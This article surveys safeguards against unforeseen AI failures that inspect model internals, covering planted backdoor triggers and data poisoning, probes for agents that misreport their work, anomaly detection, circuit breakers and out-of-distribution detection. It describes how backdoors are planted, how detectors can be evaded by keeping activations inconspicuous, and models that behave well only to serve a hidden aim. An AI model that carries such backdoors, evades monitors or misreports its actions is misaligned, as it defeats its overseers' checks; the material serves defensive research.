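# Safeguards against unspecified AI failures that work on a model's internals

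## What it means to guard against a failure no one has named

AI developers test a model before they release it and fix the failures they find. Threat-agnostic safeguards are meant to deal with the failures that testing missed. A safeguard is threat-agnostic if its builders make it without examples of the particular failure they want to stop. The safeguards described here work on a model's internal computation, meaning the numbers that a neural network produces between its input and its output. Some raise an alarm when those numbers look wrong, and others change the model so that failures are harder to produce.

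*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example of such a failure. A language model learns to answer questions about capital cities. Users often include a wrong guess, such as Quito for the capital of Peru, and the model still answers Lima. It is right about 88% of the time on ordinary test questions. But someone has tampered with part of the training data so that the model agrees with the user's guess when a question begins with "Quartz ledger:". Ordinary testing wouldn't reveal this, because testers have no reason to begin a question with those words.

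A tester is also unlikely to find the phrase by luck. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has a vocabulary of 49,152 of them. The phrase is four tokens long, so there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁸ possible strings of that length. The tester doesn't know the length, or even that there is a phrase to find. Planting one takes little effort by comparison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 tampered documents were enough to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. A hundred were too few. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

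More testing does help, within limits that statisticians know from counting species: how likely is it that the next animal belongs to a species not yet seen? Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, ask the same about failures. They write R for the probability that the next session contains a failure unlike any seen so far, and give a rule for when to stop testing such that

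P(R < ε at the moment of stopping) ≥ 1 − α,

where the developer picks the tolerance ε and the accepted chance of error α. The simplest case conveys the scale. If a developer fixes the number of sessions n in advance and sees no failure at all, the 95% upper bound on R is roughly 3/n, so 3,000 clean sessions put it near one in a thousand. For the capital-cities model, though, such a bound is true and nearly useless. The sessions are a sample of ordinary use, in which nobody types "Quartz ledger:", so R really is close to zero. The person who planted the phrase can still use it whenever they like.

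### Layers, activations and the measures of failure

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in numbers from the layer before and passes on new ones, called activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes this process as an algorithm with the activations as its intermediate results. Gaperon-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has 32 layers, and each layer represents each token of the text with 4,096 numbers. The latent space at a layer is the set of all values those numbers could take, and a token's state at that layer is one point in that space.

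A backdoor, or trojan, is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Gaperon-8B has a harmless one from its pre-training that makes it switch from English to French after a certain three-word Latin phrase. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safety training was meant to prevent, such as a role-play that gets it to answer a question it would refuse if asked plainly. The difference matters to a defender because whoever planted a backdoor may have chosen a trigger that is hard to find, while a jailbreak exploits a weakness that nobody put there on purpose.

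A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to flag reports in which an AI agent misstates what it did. They replayed transcripts of agents at work through an open-weight model, took the layer 27 activations for every token the agent wrote, and fitted a logistic regression that scores each token. A transcript's score is its highest token score.

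Three numbers recur in the evidence on all such methods. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the forbidden behaviour. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 98.9% for the Latin phrase in Gaperon-8B. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags, so a rate of 1% on a million harmless requests means 10,000 false alarms. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROC values above 0.94 for its own method and several activation-based detectors on a language model with a simple, well-learned trigger.

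AUROC can overstate a detector's usefulness more easily than the other two can. Suppose 2% of harmless cases score higher than every bad case, and the rest score lower than every bad case. The AUROC is then 0.98, which looks excellent. But an operator who can tolerate only a 1% false-alarm rate must set the threshold above every bad case, so the detector catches none of them.

### Why a defender might look inside

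Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) note in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* that the input space is too large to search exhaustively. They hypothesise that failures that are hard to provoke through the input may be easier to provoke in latent space, because a network's layers gradually turn an input into more compressed, abstract and structured representations of the concepts the network uses.

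A model can be split at some layer into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations f(x), and the second, g, turns those activations into an output. If some unknown input x* makes the model fail, then f(x*) is a point in latent space from which g produces the failure. A search over the whole latent space therefore covers every failure that an input can cause. It also covers points that no real input reaches, so some of the failures it finds could never happen. Searching activations is also easier than searching text. Activations are continuous, so the search can use the standard technique of following the slope of the error, which does not apply directly to text because text changes only in whole tokens. And if many wordings of one request lead to similar activations, a single disturbance to the activations can represent all of them.

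The latent space is still larger than the input space, because a list of 4,096 continuous numbers for each token can take far more values than a choice among fifty thousand tokens. Calling it "compact" is therefore a claim about how the network arranges its states, which can hold for one model or layer and fail for another. A practical search also starts from the activations of an ordinary input and moves only a limited distance, so it can miss a dangerous point further away. Casper and colleagues tested the idea by training models against these limited changes to their activations, with mostly favourable results on models of up to seven billion parameters.

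A model's internals may also help detect a failure as it happens. An input that triggers a failure may look ordinary to a reader, but the model has to do something with the trigger that it does not do otherwise. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to exploit this by flagging outputs that the model produced through a different internal process than it uses on a trusted set, a collection of examples on which the developer believes the model behaves well and for the right reasons. In the field's standard illustration, a model predicts that a camera will show a diamond still in its vault, but only because a thief has put a picture in front of the lens.

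### Why the failure may look ordinary

An unforeseen failure may not look unusual in a model's activations. A network learns the distinctions that its training rewards, and these may not include the one that would expose the failure. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. They scored each picture by how far its activations lay from those of the training pictures. The AUROC for telling dogs from the familiar classes was 0.537, barely better than chance. The classifier's training had never required it to separate dogs from cats, and its activations for the two overlapped.

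Where a difference exists, the defender still has to know which directions of latent space to measure it in. In the same experiments, the directions that best exposed one unfamiliar set of images did worse on other sets than the full set of directions did, so the right choice depended on the unfamiliar data, which a defender lacks. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that no guarantee of learning to detect unfamiliar data holds for every distribution, so any guarantee requires some assumption about the distributions.

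Some failures are deliberately made to look ordinary. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* includes a backdoored model trained with an extra objective meant to keep its activations inconspicuous, and every activation-based detector used for comparison did worse on it. A model could also fail without any change in the mechanism behind its behaviour. It might behave well on the trusted set only because doing so serves some aim of its own, then later misbehave in pursuit of the same aim. A detector that describes the mechanism too coarsely would find no difference between the two cases.

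This is a strong case against guaranteeing that a safeguard will work, but a weaker one against trying to build one. Random sampling aside, the output depends only on the activations at the cut, so two inputs with identical activations there get identical outputs. An input that causes a failure must therefore produce different activations there from any harmless input that gets a proper answer. That difference may or may not be large compared with the ordinary variation among harmless inputs, so it has to be measured for each model and each failure.

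A defence can miss a failure if it looks for the wrong property. Gaperon-8B has a trigger that makes it switch from English to French, and Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell the two languages apart at every layer. Between roughly layers 17 and 26, the probes classed the triggered text as English. Yet corrupting the last token's activations at any layer made the French disappear, which showed that the instruction to switch was already there. The researchers conclude that a defence that looks for language-like signals in those layers would miss the trigger entirely. However, they trained the probes on only 30 pairs of sentences, and they say the direction that separates French from English is poorly defined in most of those layers. They also didn't try a detector that looks for anything unusual. The result is therefore mainly evidence against deciding in advance which property will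 reveal a failure.

### Detecting and hardening

Sharkey and colleagues list monitoring a model for signs of danger and modifying its internal mechanisms as separate goals, and safeguards can be divided the same way. A detector computes a score while the model runs, without changing the model. Somebody has to choose the threshold and decide whether an alarm leads to a refusal, a human review or a shutdown, and somebody has to put up with the false alarms. Probes and mechanistic anomaly detection work this way, as does out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs that don't resemble the training data.

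Hardening changes the model before anyone uses it. In latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues tested, the model learns to behave well while the trainer disturbs its activations in the most harmful direction the search can find. Circuit-breaker training diverts the activations that accompany harmful output, so that the output fails. Hardening requires no threshold at run time, but the operator gets no alert when the defence fails, and any loss of ability affects every user.

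Hardening and detection require different evidence. The relevant measures for a hardened model are its attack success rate and how well it still does its ordinary work. For a detector, the measure is the share of bad cases it catches at a false-alarm rate the operator can accept. A developer can use both, but should harden the model first, because hardening shifts the activations and a detector fitted to the old model would need refitting.

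### What each method still needs

Every one of these methods needs something from its builder, and what it needs limits what it can claim.

| Method | Type | What the builder must supply | What can stay unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution detection on activations | Detects | Ordinary data and a measure of distance | The unfamiliar input |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Detects | A trusted set and a way to compare internal routes | The trigger and the failure |
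| Probe for a broad property | Detects | Examples labelled for one concept, such as deception | The situation in which the concept appears |
| Latent adversarial training | Hardens | Examples of good behaviour, a layer and a maximum size of disturbance | The input that triggers the failure |
| Circuit breaker | Hardens | Harmful outputs, and harmless text whose activations should stay the same | The attack that leads to the output |

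Some of these demands are harder to meet than they look. A trusted set has to cover ordinary use broadly, or the detector will flag everything new. It also has to be clean, because if it includes triggered examples, the backdoor's route through the model will count as normal. The size of the disturbance is a single number, but Casper and colleagues concede that it is difficult to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

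"Threat-agnostic" is therefore a matter of degree. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) call their method "attack-agnostic" on the grounds that the internal state behind a harmful output does not depend on the attack that led to it. That is a fair description of the training idea, which needs no list of attacks but does need a well-defined set of harmful outputs. The claim does not cover harms outside that set. However, the researchers chose their settings with the help of fixed attack cases from the validation part of HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attacks. They then used HarmBench for the evaluation as well.

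A defence's design set includes all the attacks, behaviours and data that influenced how it was trained, tuned or chosen. Training data is only the most visible part. Casper and colleagues trained without any examples that trigger a failure, but they chose which layer to disturb by comparing clean and robust performance across layers, so those robustness measurements also shaped the defence. Zhang and colleagues had few real cases of concealment and evasive wording, so they added synthetic dialogues built from twelve scenario templates.

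A claim that a safeguard stops "unseen" attacks means little unless we know what was in the design set. The attacks may be new prompts of a familiar kind, or they may come from a withheld attack family, a kind of attack that the developers kept out of the design set and used only for the final test. The harm may also be new, and success against a new attack aimed at a familiar harm is no evidence that the safeguard would stop a new harm.

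## What detecting unfamiliar inputs in image classifiers has taught

An image classifier trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks gives one of those three answers for any picture, even one of a teapot. Out-of-distribution detection tries to flag the teapot when nobody has specified in advance that teapots might appear. Researchers have worked on this version of the problem since 2016, which makes it the longest trial so far of detecting problems that nobody specified. It is also an easy version, because nobody is trying to hide the teapot and the testers know which pictures show unfamiliar things, although checks found that they had misjudged some of them.

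### Confidence and distance

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a score z_k, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The simplest detector flags an input when the largest of these probabilities is low. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested it on image, text and speech models in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as birds and trucks. Its top probability separated CIFAR-10 pictures from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. For a classifier trained on handwritten digits, the AUROC for separating digits from printed letters was 0.85.

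The probabilities were misleading, with the digit classifier giving random noise an average top probability of 91%. Because softmax uses exponentials, a class whose score is 3 points ahead of another gets about 20 times the other's probability, so even a meaningless input can produce a confident answer. The detector still worked because real digits usually got even higher top probabilities, and AUROC depends only on how inputs are ranked.

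An input can also get a confident answer because it lies far from all the training data, deep on one side of the boundary between two classes. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measured distance instead. They took the activations f(x) at the layer before the last and computed the average μ_c for each class c. They also computed one covariance matrix Σ for all classes together, which records how widely the activations spread around their class averages in each direction. Their score is

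M(x) = max_c −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

The expression after the minus sign is the squared Mahalanobis distance, so M(x) is high when the activations are close to at least one class average. The inverse of Σ gives more weight to distance in directions where ordinary data varies little.

Suppose there is a single class centred on (0, 0), with a variance of 4 along the first axis, 0.25 along the second, and no correlation between them. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the centre. Their Mahalanobis distances are

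√(2²/4) = 1 and √(2²/0.25) = 4.

M(x) uses the squares, so the scores are −1 and −16. The first point is ordinary and the second is well outside the usual range.

Lee and colleagues tested detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, using pictures of house numbers as the unfamiliar data. They set the threshold so that 95% of familiar pictures passed. The top-probability detector caught 32.5% of the house numbers, and Mahalanobis distance alone caught 54.5%. A version of the Mahalanobis method that also altered each picture slightly before scoring it and combined the scores from several layers caught 96.4%.

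However, some of the best results depended heavily on having samples of the supposedly unknown data. The researchers tuned the fuller version's settings with 1,000 pictures from the same house-number collection. When they instead used deliberately altered familiar pictures for tuning, the share caught fell to 75.8%. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, although for some other pairings it hardly changed. Even the lower figures are more than double those of the top-probability detector.

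Lee and colleagues also ran an early test on withheld attacks, fitting the detector to pictures altered by one simple attack and trying it on three others. For the CIFAR-10 network, the detector's AUROC on one of these was 0.939, compared with 0.958 for a detector fitted to that attack. On another, it was 0.781, compared with 0.916. The detector transferred, but how well depended on the attack, so a developer who had tested only the first of these two withheld attacks would have overestimated how well it transferred.

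### When unfamiliar pictures look more likely

A more direct approach, in principle, is to use a generative model that assigns a probability density to every possible picture, and to flag the pictures with low density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tried this with Glow, a model that computes the density exactly. They reported density in bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density. When they trained Glow on CIFAR-10, new CIFAR-10 pictures averaged 3.46 and pictures of house numbers, which were not in the training data, averaged 2.39, so the model gave the unfamiliar pictures higher density on average.

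The detector would therefore have ranked the inputs in the wrong order. The same thing happened with a model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave handwritten digits a score of 1.83 and new clothing pictures 2.96. Two other kinds of generative model had the same fault, and averaging five separately trained Glow models didn't fix it.

The explanation is that, in many dimensions, the points of highest density can be unlike typical samples. Suppose we draw 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, one for each colour value in a CIFAR-10 picture. The density is highest where every number is zero, at about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density of a typical draw, yet a draw practically never lands near that point. Similarly, a picture with little variation can have a very high density even though it is unlike the pictures in the data.

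House-number pictures have roughly the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 pictures but vary less. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues derived that the expected log-density of house numbers exceeds that of CIFAR-10 by approximately

(1/2σ²)(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

The three numbers come from the differences in pixel variance in the three colour channels. σ² is the variance of the model's base distribution, and the α terms depend on the learned weights. Squares can't be negative, so no choice of weights reverses the order. When the researchers also pulled pixel values towards grey, the model assigned the pictures a higher likelihood, as the formula predicts.

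A detector could also flag unusually high densities, which would catch the house numbers. It would work less well on unfamiliar pictures whose densities overlap with those of familiar ones. For example, a Glow model trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, assigned CIFAR pictures only modestly higher densities than ImageNet's own.

### Rankings that change with the test set

Papers introducing a new detector usually reported that it beat the older ones. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) tested several detectors on the same 16 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets, without using any unfamiliar samples for tuning. Mahalanobis distance beat top probability on 14 of the 16 pairs, but on only 7 when the researchers cut the training data to a tenth. The same cut reduced its wins against ODIN, a refinement of the top-probability score,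 from 12 to 3. The researchers attribute the drop to the method's covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

They also built two small datasets of points on a plane to show that the reversals aren't an accident of implementation. In one, the unfamiliar points lay far from all the familiar points and well away from the boundary between the two familiar classes. A distance detector got an AUROC of 1, while top probability got 0 because the classifier was more confident about every unfamiliar point than about any familiar one. In the other, the unfamiliar points lay near the boundary, close to a few stray familiar points. Top probability got 1 on this dataset, and distance got 0.325.

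A larger comparison, *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), put more than 30 methods into one codebase because results from separate papers were often not comparable. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to 40 methods and fixed a flaw in the first version, where the sample outliers for training included classes from the test. The AUROC values below come from v1.5. The "near" collections are harder to tell from the familiar data than the "far" ones.

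| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.880 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.906 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH, which trims the activations before scoring | 0.753 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH is the worst of the four on CIFAR-10 and the best on ImageNet. A developer who picked the nearest-example detector for its CIFAR-10 score would have done worse than the 2016 baseline on ImageNet's near collections. The Mahalanobis detector, which was strong in its original 2018 tests, scores below that baseline in every column. The version that combines several layers scores even lower, at 0.497 on ImageNet's near collections, which is no better than guessing.

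These tests also leave out a common source of false alarms. A detector may flag a blurry photograph of a dog as unfamiliar, even though the classifier should still label it. The OpenOOD team therefore added tests in which a detector has to accept blurred or restyled pictures of familiar classes while still flagging new classes. Every method they tried had serious difficulty with this.

### Familiar objects in the unfamiliar pictures

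Some test sets of supposedly unfamiliar images contained familiar objects. For *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) looked through 400 random pictures from each of a dozen collections that researchers had been using as unfamiliar data for ImageNet classifiers. An object from an ImageNet class appeared in 59.5% of the pictures from Places and 57.0% of those from Species. Some overlaps were in the labels, such as "hayfield" in one collection and "hay" in ImageNet. Others were incidental, such as zebras in a collection of striped textures.

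The mislabelled pictures made detectors look worse than they were, and penalised good ones most. If a strong classifier recognises the oranges behind a flying fox and confidently labels the picture "orange", this counts as a missed detection, while a weaker classifier that fails to recognise the oranges scores better. Removing the mislabelled pictures from Species cut the miss rate by 25.6 percentage points for top probability and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance.

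The contamination also affects the OpenOOD figures. One of the two near collections for ImageNet is SSB-hard, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found familiar objects in 41.6% of the images they sampled from it. If those images score like any other familiar image, a perfect detector would get an AUROC of 0.584 + 0.416 × 0.5 ≈ 0.79 on that collection. The other near collection is clean, so the ceiling for the average of the two is about 0.90, and the low scores in that column are partly due to contamination.

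Bitterwolf and colleagues built the clean collection, NINCO, which has 5,879 pictures in 64 classes, and checked every picture by hand. Their best detector combined Mahalanobis distance with a network first trained on a larger version of ImageNet. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pictures, it failed to flag 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which it classified as sea lions, and 84% of the doughnuts, which it classified as bagels. The seal pictures contain enough information to identify the animal, because a network trained with fur seals as a class correctly labelled 92% of them.

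The researchers also tried simple synthetic images that any detector ought to flag, such as the plain black picture a broken camera might send. On one common network, Mahalanobis distance accepted every black, white and grey picture as familiar, while top probability flagged them all. The Mahalanobis detector failed several such tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. These failures would not have shown up in an average over natural photographs.

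### Why no detector is strong against everything

The reversals have a general cause. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% can flag only a region of inputs that contains 5% of the ordinary ones. Twenty such detectors could divide up all possible inputs, each flagging a different region. If an unfamiliar source produced inputs only in the first region, the first detector would catch all of them and the other nineteen would catch none. For a source whose inputs all fell in another region, a different detector would do best. The best statistical test against a known alternative compares how likely an input is under that alternative with how likely it is under ordinary conditions. If no alternative is specified, the first likelihood can't be calculated.

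The argument applies only where unfamiliar inputs overlap with ordinary ones. If a detector flags only regions that ordinary inputs never reach, it causes no false alarms. OpenOOD v1.5 in effect assumes this separation, because its formal definition counts data as out-of-distribution only if nearly all of it falls where ordinary data has a vanishingly small probability. A picture of a car meets this condition for an animal classifier. But the detector has to learn from ordinary examples alone which regions ordinary inputs never reach. And if it works on activations, two kinds of picture may overlap in their activations even when the pictures themselves are distinct, as the dogs and cats did in the experiment by Li and colleagues.

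*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* studies the problem using "probably approximately correct" learning, a theory of when enough training data lets an algorithm come close to the best possible result with high probability. It uses a condition that every learnable case must meet to prove that detection is unlearnable in several settings. It also notes that some assumptions behind these impossibility results may not hold in practice.

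Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, found that several of the negative results become positive if the requirement is weakened from uniform to non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one amount of training data that is enough for every case under consideration, while non-uniform learnability allows the amount to depend on the case. A non-uniform guarantee is less useful to a developer who wants to know when to stop collecting data, because the amount needed may depend on facts about the unfamiliar inputs that the developer doesn't have.

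### Training on sample outliers

If the missing piece is an alternative, a developer can supply one. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors on ordinary data together with a large collection of other images or text. The hope is that a detector which has practised on many outliers will also catch kinds it has never met. For a classifier, the training minimises

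ordinary loss + λ × outlier loss,

where the outlier loss is lowest when the classifier spreads its probability evenly over the classes, and λ sets how much this counts. With ten classes, an even spread gives an outlier loss of 2.30. An answer with 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others gives 4.15. The training therefore pushes the classifier towards low confidence on the sample outliers, which makes the top-probability detector more useful. The technique also reduced the trouble with generative models that rate house numbers as more likely than CIFAR-10.

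Training with outliers helped unevenly in the 2023 comparison by Zhang and colleagues. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, it raised AUROC from 0.803 with plain top probability to 0.883 on the near collections, and from 0.778 to 0.814 on the far ones. For a classifier trained on a 200-class portion of ImageNet, it raised the near figure from 0.833 to 0.848 but lowered the far figure from 0.901 to 0.890. It also lowered ordinary accuracy by about half a percentage point for both classifiers. ASH, which uses no outliers, reached 0.939 on the far collections for the ImageNet classifier.

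The gain on CIFAR-100 needs careful interpretation because the sample outliers and one of the two near test collections both came from ImageNet. Their classes didn't overlap, but the shared source made that test collection less unfamiliar to the model than it seems. The team didn't test the method on the full ImageNet, partly because they could hardly find outliers that didn't overlap with the test data.

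Outlier Exposure is only partly threat-agnostic, because the sample outliers are part of the design set. The builder names no particular threat but does decide what counts as unusual. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that the approach falls short when the normal data is very diverse or the anomalies are subtle. On a dataset of images of manufactured goods, random natural photographs worked poorly as sample outliers.

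### Newer methods and an objection to all of them

The Mahalanobis detector's 2023 scores are already out of date. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced part of the detector's trouble to the length of the activation vector, which can strongly affect the score. For example, if a class average is at (3, 0) and the variance is 1 in every direction, a familiar picture with strong activations at (6, 0) is 3 units from the average. An unfamiliar picture with weak activations at (0.5, 1) is only 2.7 units away, so it looks more ordinary than the familiar one. Scaling all three vectors to length 1 puts the familiar picture exactly at the average and the unfamiliar one 1.05 units from it.

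The repair consists only of that scaling and needs no retraining. In every case Müller and Hein considered, the repaired detector beat nearest-example distance and a detector based only on direction. The scaled activations are also closer to the bell-shaped distribution that the Mahalanobis formula assumes. The repair works because, for these networks and test sets, length mostly obscured the difference between ordinary and unfamiliar inputs. However, the repaired detector can't catch an unfamiliar input whose activations differ from ordinary ones only in length.

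Li and colleagues object to the whole approach because such detectors don't measure whether a picture comes from outside the training distribution. A low top probability shows that the classifier can't clearly assign the picture to one familiar class, which also happens with an ordinary picture of an animal half hidden behind a tree. A large distance shows that the activations are unusual for the classes the network learned.

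The fur seals illustrate this objection well, because their activations resembled those of ordinary sea lions. But the scores can be informative even if they measure something else. For the CIFAR-10 classifier in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, AUROC on the far collections was 0.907 for top probability and 0.897 for Mahalanobis distance.

### What carries over to language models

The lessons about testing apply almost unchanged to language models. Anyone judging a detector should ask whether its builders tuned it on samples of what it is meant to catch, since that alone made the difference between 91.9% and 41.9% in one of the 2018 tests. They should also look for separate results on each kind of failure and on some trivial cases, such as an empty prompt or one word repeated a thousand times. Finally, somebody needs to read the test cases, because a collection of jailbreak prompts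 may include many that the model refused. If a detector's job is to flag harmful behaviour, it is correct not to flag those.

Small differences in text were already hard to detect in 2016. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a model to label parts of speech in newspaper articles, then tried to detect words from other sources. The AUROC was 0.80 for tweets but only 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer to newspaper style.

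The detectors themselves may transfer less well to language models. A low top probability is a warning sign when one of ten classes should fit, but a sentence can often continue in many acceptable ways, so a language model's next-word probabilities are often spread out when nothing is wrong. The Mahalanobis formula needs class averages, and a language model has no fixed list of classes. But researchers have adapted the formula to language models, and it is one of the standard comparisons in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. Outlier Exposure looks least promising, because ordinary use of a language model is extremely diverse and the failures that matter may be subtle.

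Language models differ from image classifiers in having had very broad training, which could help the defender. In the NINCO tests, networks with broader earlier training often gave distance detectors better activations. However, the benefit varied a great deal with the type of training, and some of the most accurate networks were surprisingly poor at detection.

The larger difference is what counts as a failure. When a classifier of aeroplanes, cats and trucks receives a teapot, every answer it can give is wrong, so the unfamiliar input is itself the problem. A language model may answer a very strange question well, and it may fail on a question that is ordinary except for two words at the beginning, as the capital-cities model did with "Quartz ledger:". A detector that only measures how unusual the input is would raise a false alarm on the strange question and could easily miss the failure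 on the ordinary one.

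## Deciding what counts as a normal reason for a model's output

Mechanistic anomaly detection judges an output by how the model produced it, so in principle it could catch a failure on an input that looks ordinary. Paul Christiano set out the idea in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs don't reveal it. Nobody has yet built the method as he described it, but the proposal is still useful as a standard for judging the cruder detectors that researchers have built since.

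Christiano's example is a diamond in a vault with cameras pointed at it. A model predicts very accurately what the cameras will show over the next hour, and the owner uses it to choose between plans for protecting the diamond. The model predicts pictures of a diamond if a plan keeps robbers out, but also if a plan lets a robber swap the diamond for a convincing fake. An owner who looks only at the predicted pictures can't tell the two plans apart.

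But the model may predict the same pictures for different reasons. Normally a diamond looks the same from one frame to the next because light keeps bouncing off the same stable object. If a robber swaps in a copy between two frames, the picture stays the same only because the robber studied the diamond and made the copy match. The owner could collect cases in which the diamond certainly stayed put, find out why the model predicts a diamond in those cases, and check whether it does so for the same reason in each new case. Christiano suspects that no robber could steal the diamond and still have a diamond appear on camera for the normal reason.

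### The general problem

The problem has three ingredients: a function, a trusted set and a new input. The function f combines the model with some property of its output and returns a number, such as how strongly the model predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On the trusted set D, f varies around its average, E[f]. Given a new input x*, we want to know how much of the difference

f(x*) − E[f]

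comes from the reasons that explain the variation on D, and how much comes from new ones.

A model can respond to an unusual input for a normal reason. Mark Xu, who developed the idea with Christiano, gave an example in a 2023 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. A model that has learned to add may receive larger numbers than any it was trained on, but if it adds them by the same procedure, it is behaving normally. A model can also handle an ordinary input abnormally, for example if it acts against its users at random once in a billion cases.

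Reasons can be compared without anyone understanding them. Jenner (2024), in *A gentle introduction to mechanistic anomaly detection*, describes the method as similar to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's parts do, except that humans don't need to understand the answer. A detector might only need to establish that an output depended on a part of the network that didn't matter on the trusted set, without establishing that this part represents a fake diamond.

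### The tolerance rule

A developer can rarely be certain that a trusted set contains no bad cases, and Christiano's rule allows for a few. Suppose the diamond can appear safe for N separate reasons, and reason k accounts for a share p_k of the cases in the trusted set, with the shares adding up to 1. The developer doesn't know which reasons are bad, but has chosen the cases carefully enough to believe that the bad reasons together account for a share smaller than a small tolerance ε.

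Any set of reasons S could then be the full set of good ones if it explains nearly everything, meaning that

Σ_{k in S} p_k ≥ 1 − ε.

Christiano calls such a set "plausibly good". For a new input x on which the diamond appears safe, the detector goes through all the plausibly good sets and finds the one that explains x worst:

score(x) = min over plausibly good S of (the share of the effect on x that S explains).

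A low score means that x may depend on a reason the developer has no grounds to trust, so the detector flags it.

Suppose a model's output has four possible reasons. Nobody comes near the vault in 0.60 of the trusted cases, a locked door turns a robber away in 0.30, a guard catches one in 0.09, and someone has put a picture in front of the camera in 0.01. The developer sees the four shares without the descriptions and picks a tolerance of 0.02, so a plausibly good set must add up to at least 0.98. The full set qualifies, and so do the first three reasons, which add up to 0.99. Leaving out the guard gives only 0.91, so every plausibly good set includes the first three. An input that rests only on these three scores 1. One that rests on the picture alone scores 0, because the set of three doesn't explain it at all. If half of an input's effect comes from the picture and half from the locked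 door, it scores 0.5, and the developer has to decide whether that is low enough to flag.

The result depends heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance | What a plausibly good set can leave out | Inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Nothing | None, so tampering passes |
| 0.02 | The picture | Tampering only |
| 0.10 | The guard, the picture or both | Tampering, and every robbery the guard stopped |

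A set can leave out a single reason exactly when that reason's share is at most ε. So for inputs that rest on one reason, the rule flags every reason that was rare in the trusted set. This works if tampering was rarer in that set than every good reason.

That condition fails when good behaviour has many small causes. With a hundred good reasons of 0.01 each and a tolerance of 0.02, the rule would flag every input where the output depended on just one of them. Christiano gives an extreme version with a billion equally important reasons and a tolerance of one in a billion. He considers these false alarms manageable, because the developer can lower the tolerance or have the AI favour plans that work for the usual mix of reasons. However, a lower tolerance requires a trusted set with a smaller share of bad cases, because the tolerance has to stay above that share.

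The rule must also restrict what counts as a reason. Christiano wants reasons to behave like the terms of a sum, so that a set includes or leaves out each one as a whole. If a set could instead be made up of individual cases, any new input could be included or excluded arbitrarily, which would make the score meaningless.

### What an explanation would have to be

There is no ready-made list of the reasons for a real network's outputs and how much each contributes, so a method has to extract an explanation of the model's behaviour from its weights. A detector must be able to remove parts of this explanation and see what the rest still accounts for. Requiring a mathematical proof would be too demanding, because nobody expects to prove that a large network's weights make it treat objects as permanent.

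ARC's preferred candidate is a heuristic argument. Xu described it to Filan in terms of the paper *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, which he wrote with Christiano and Eric Neyman. We start by assuming that quantities are unrelated unless someone points out a relation. For two quantities A and B, the first guess is

E[AB] = E[A] × E[B],

and an argument that they are correlated corrects this to

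E[AB] = E[A] × E[B] + Cov(A, B).

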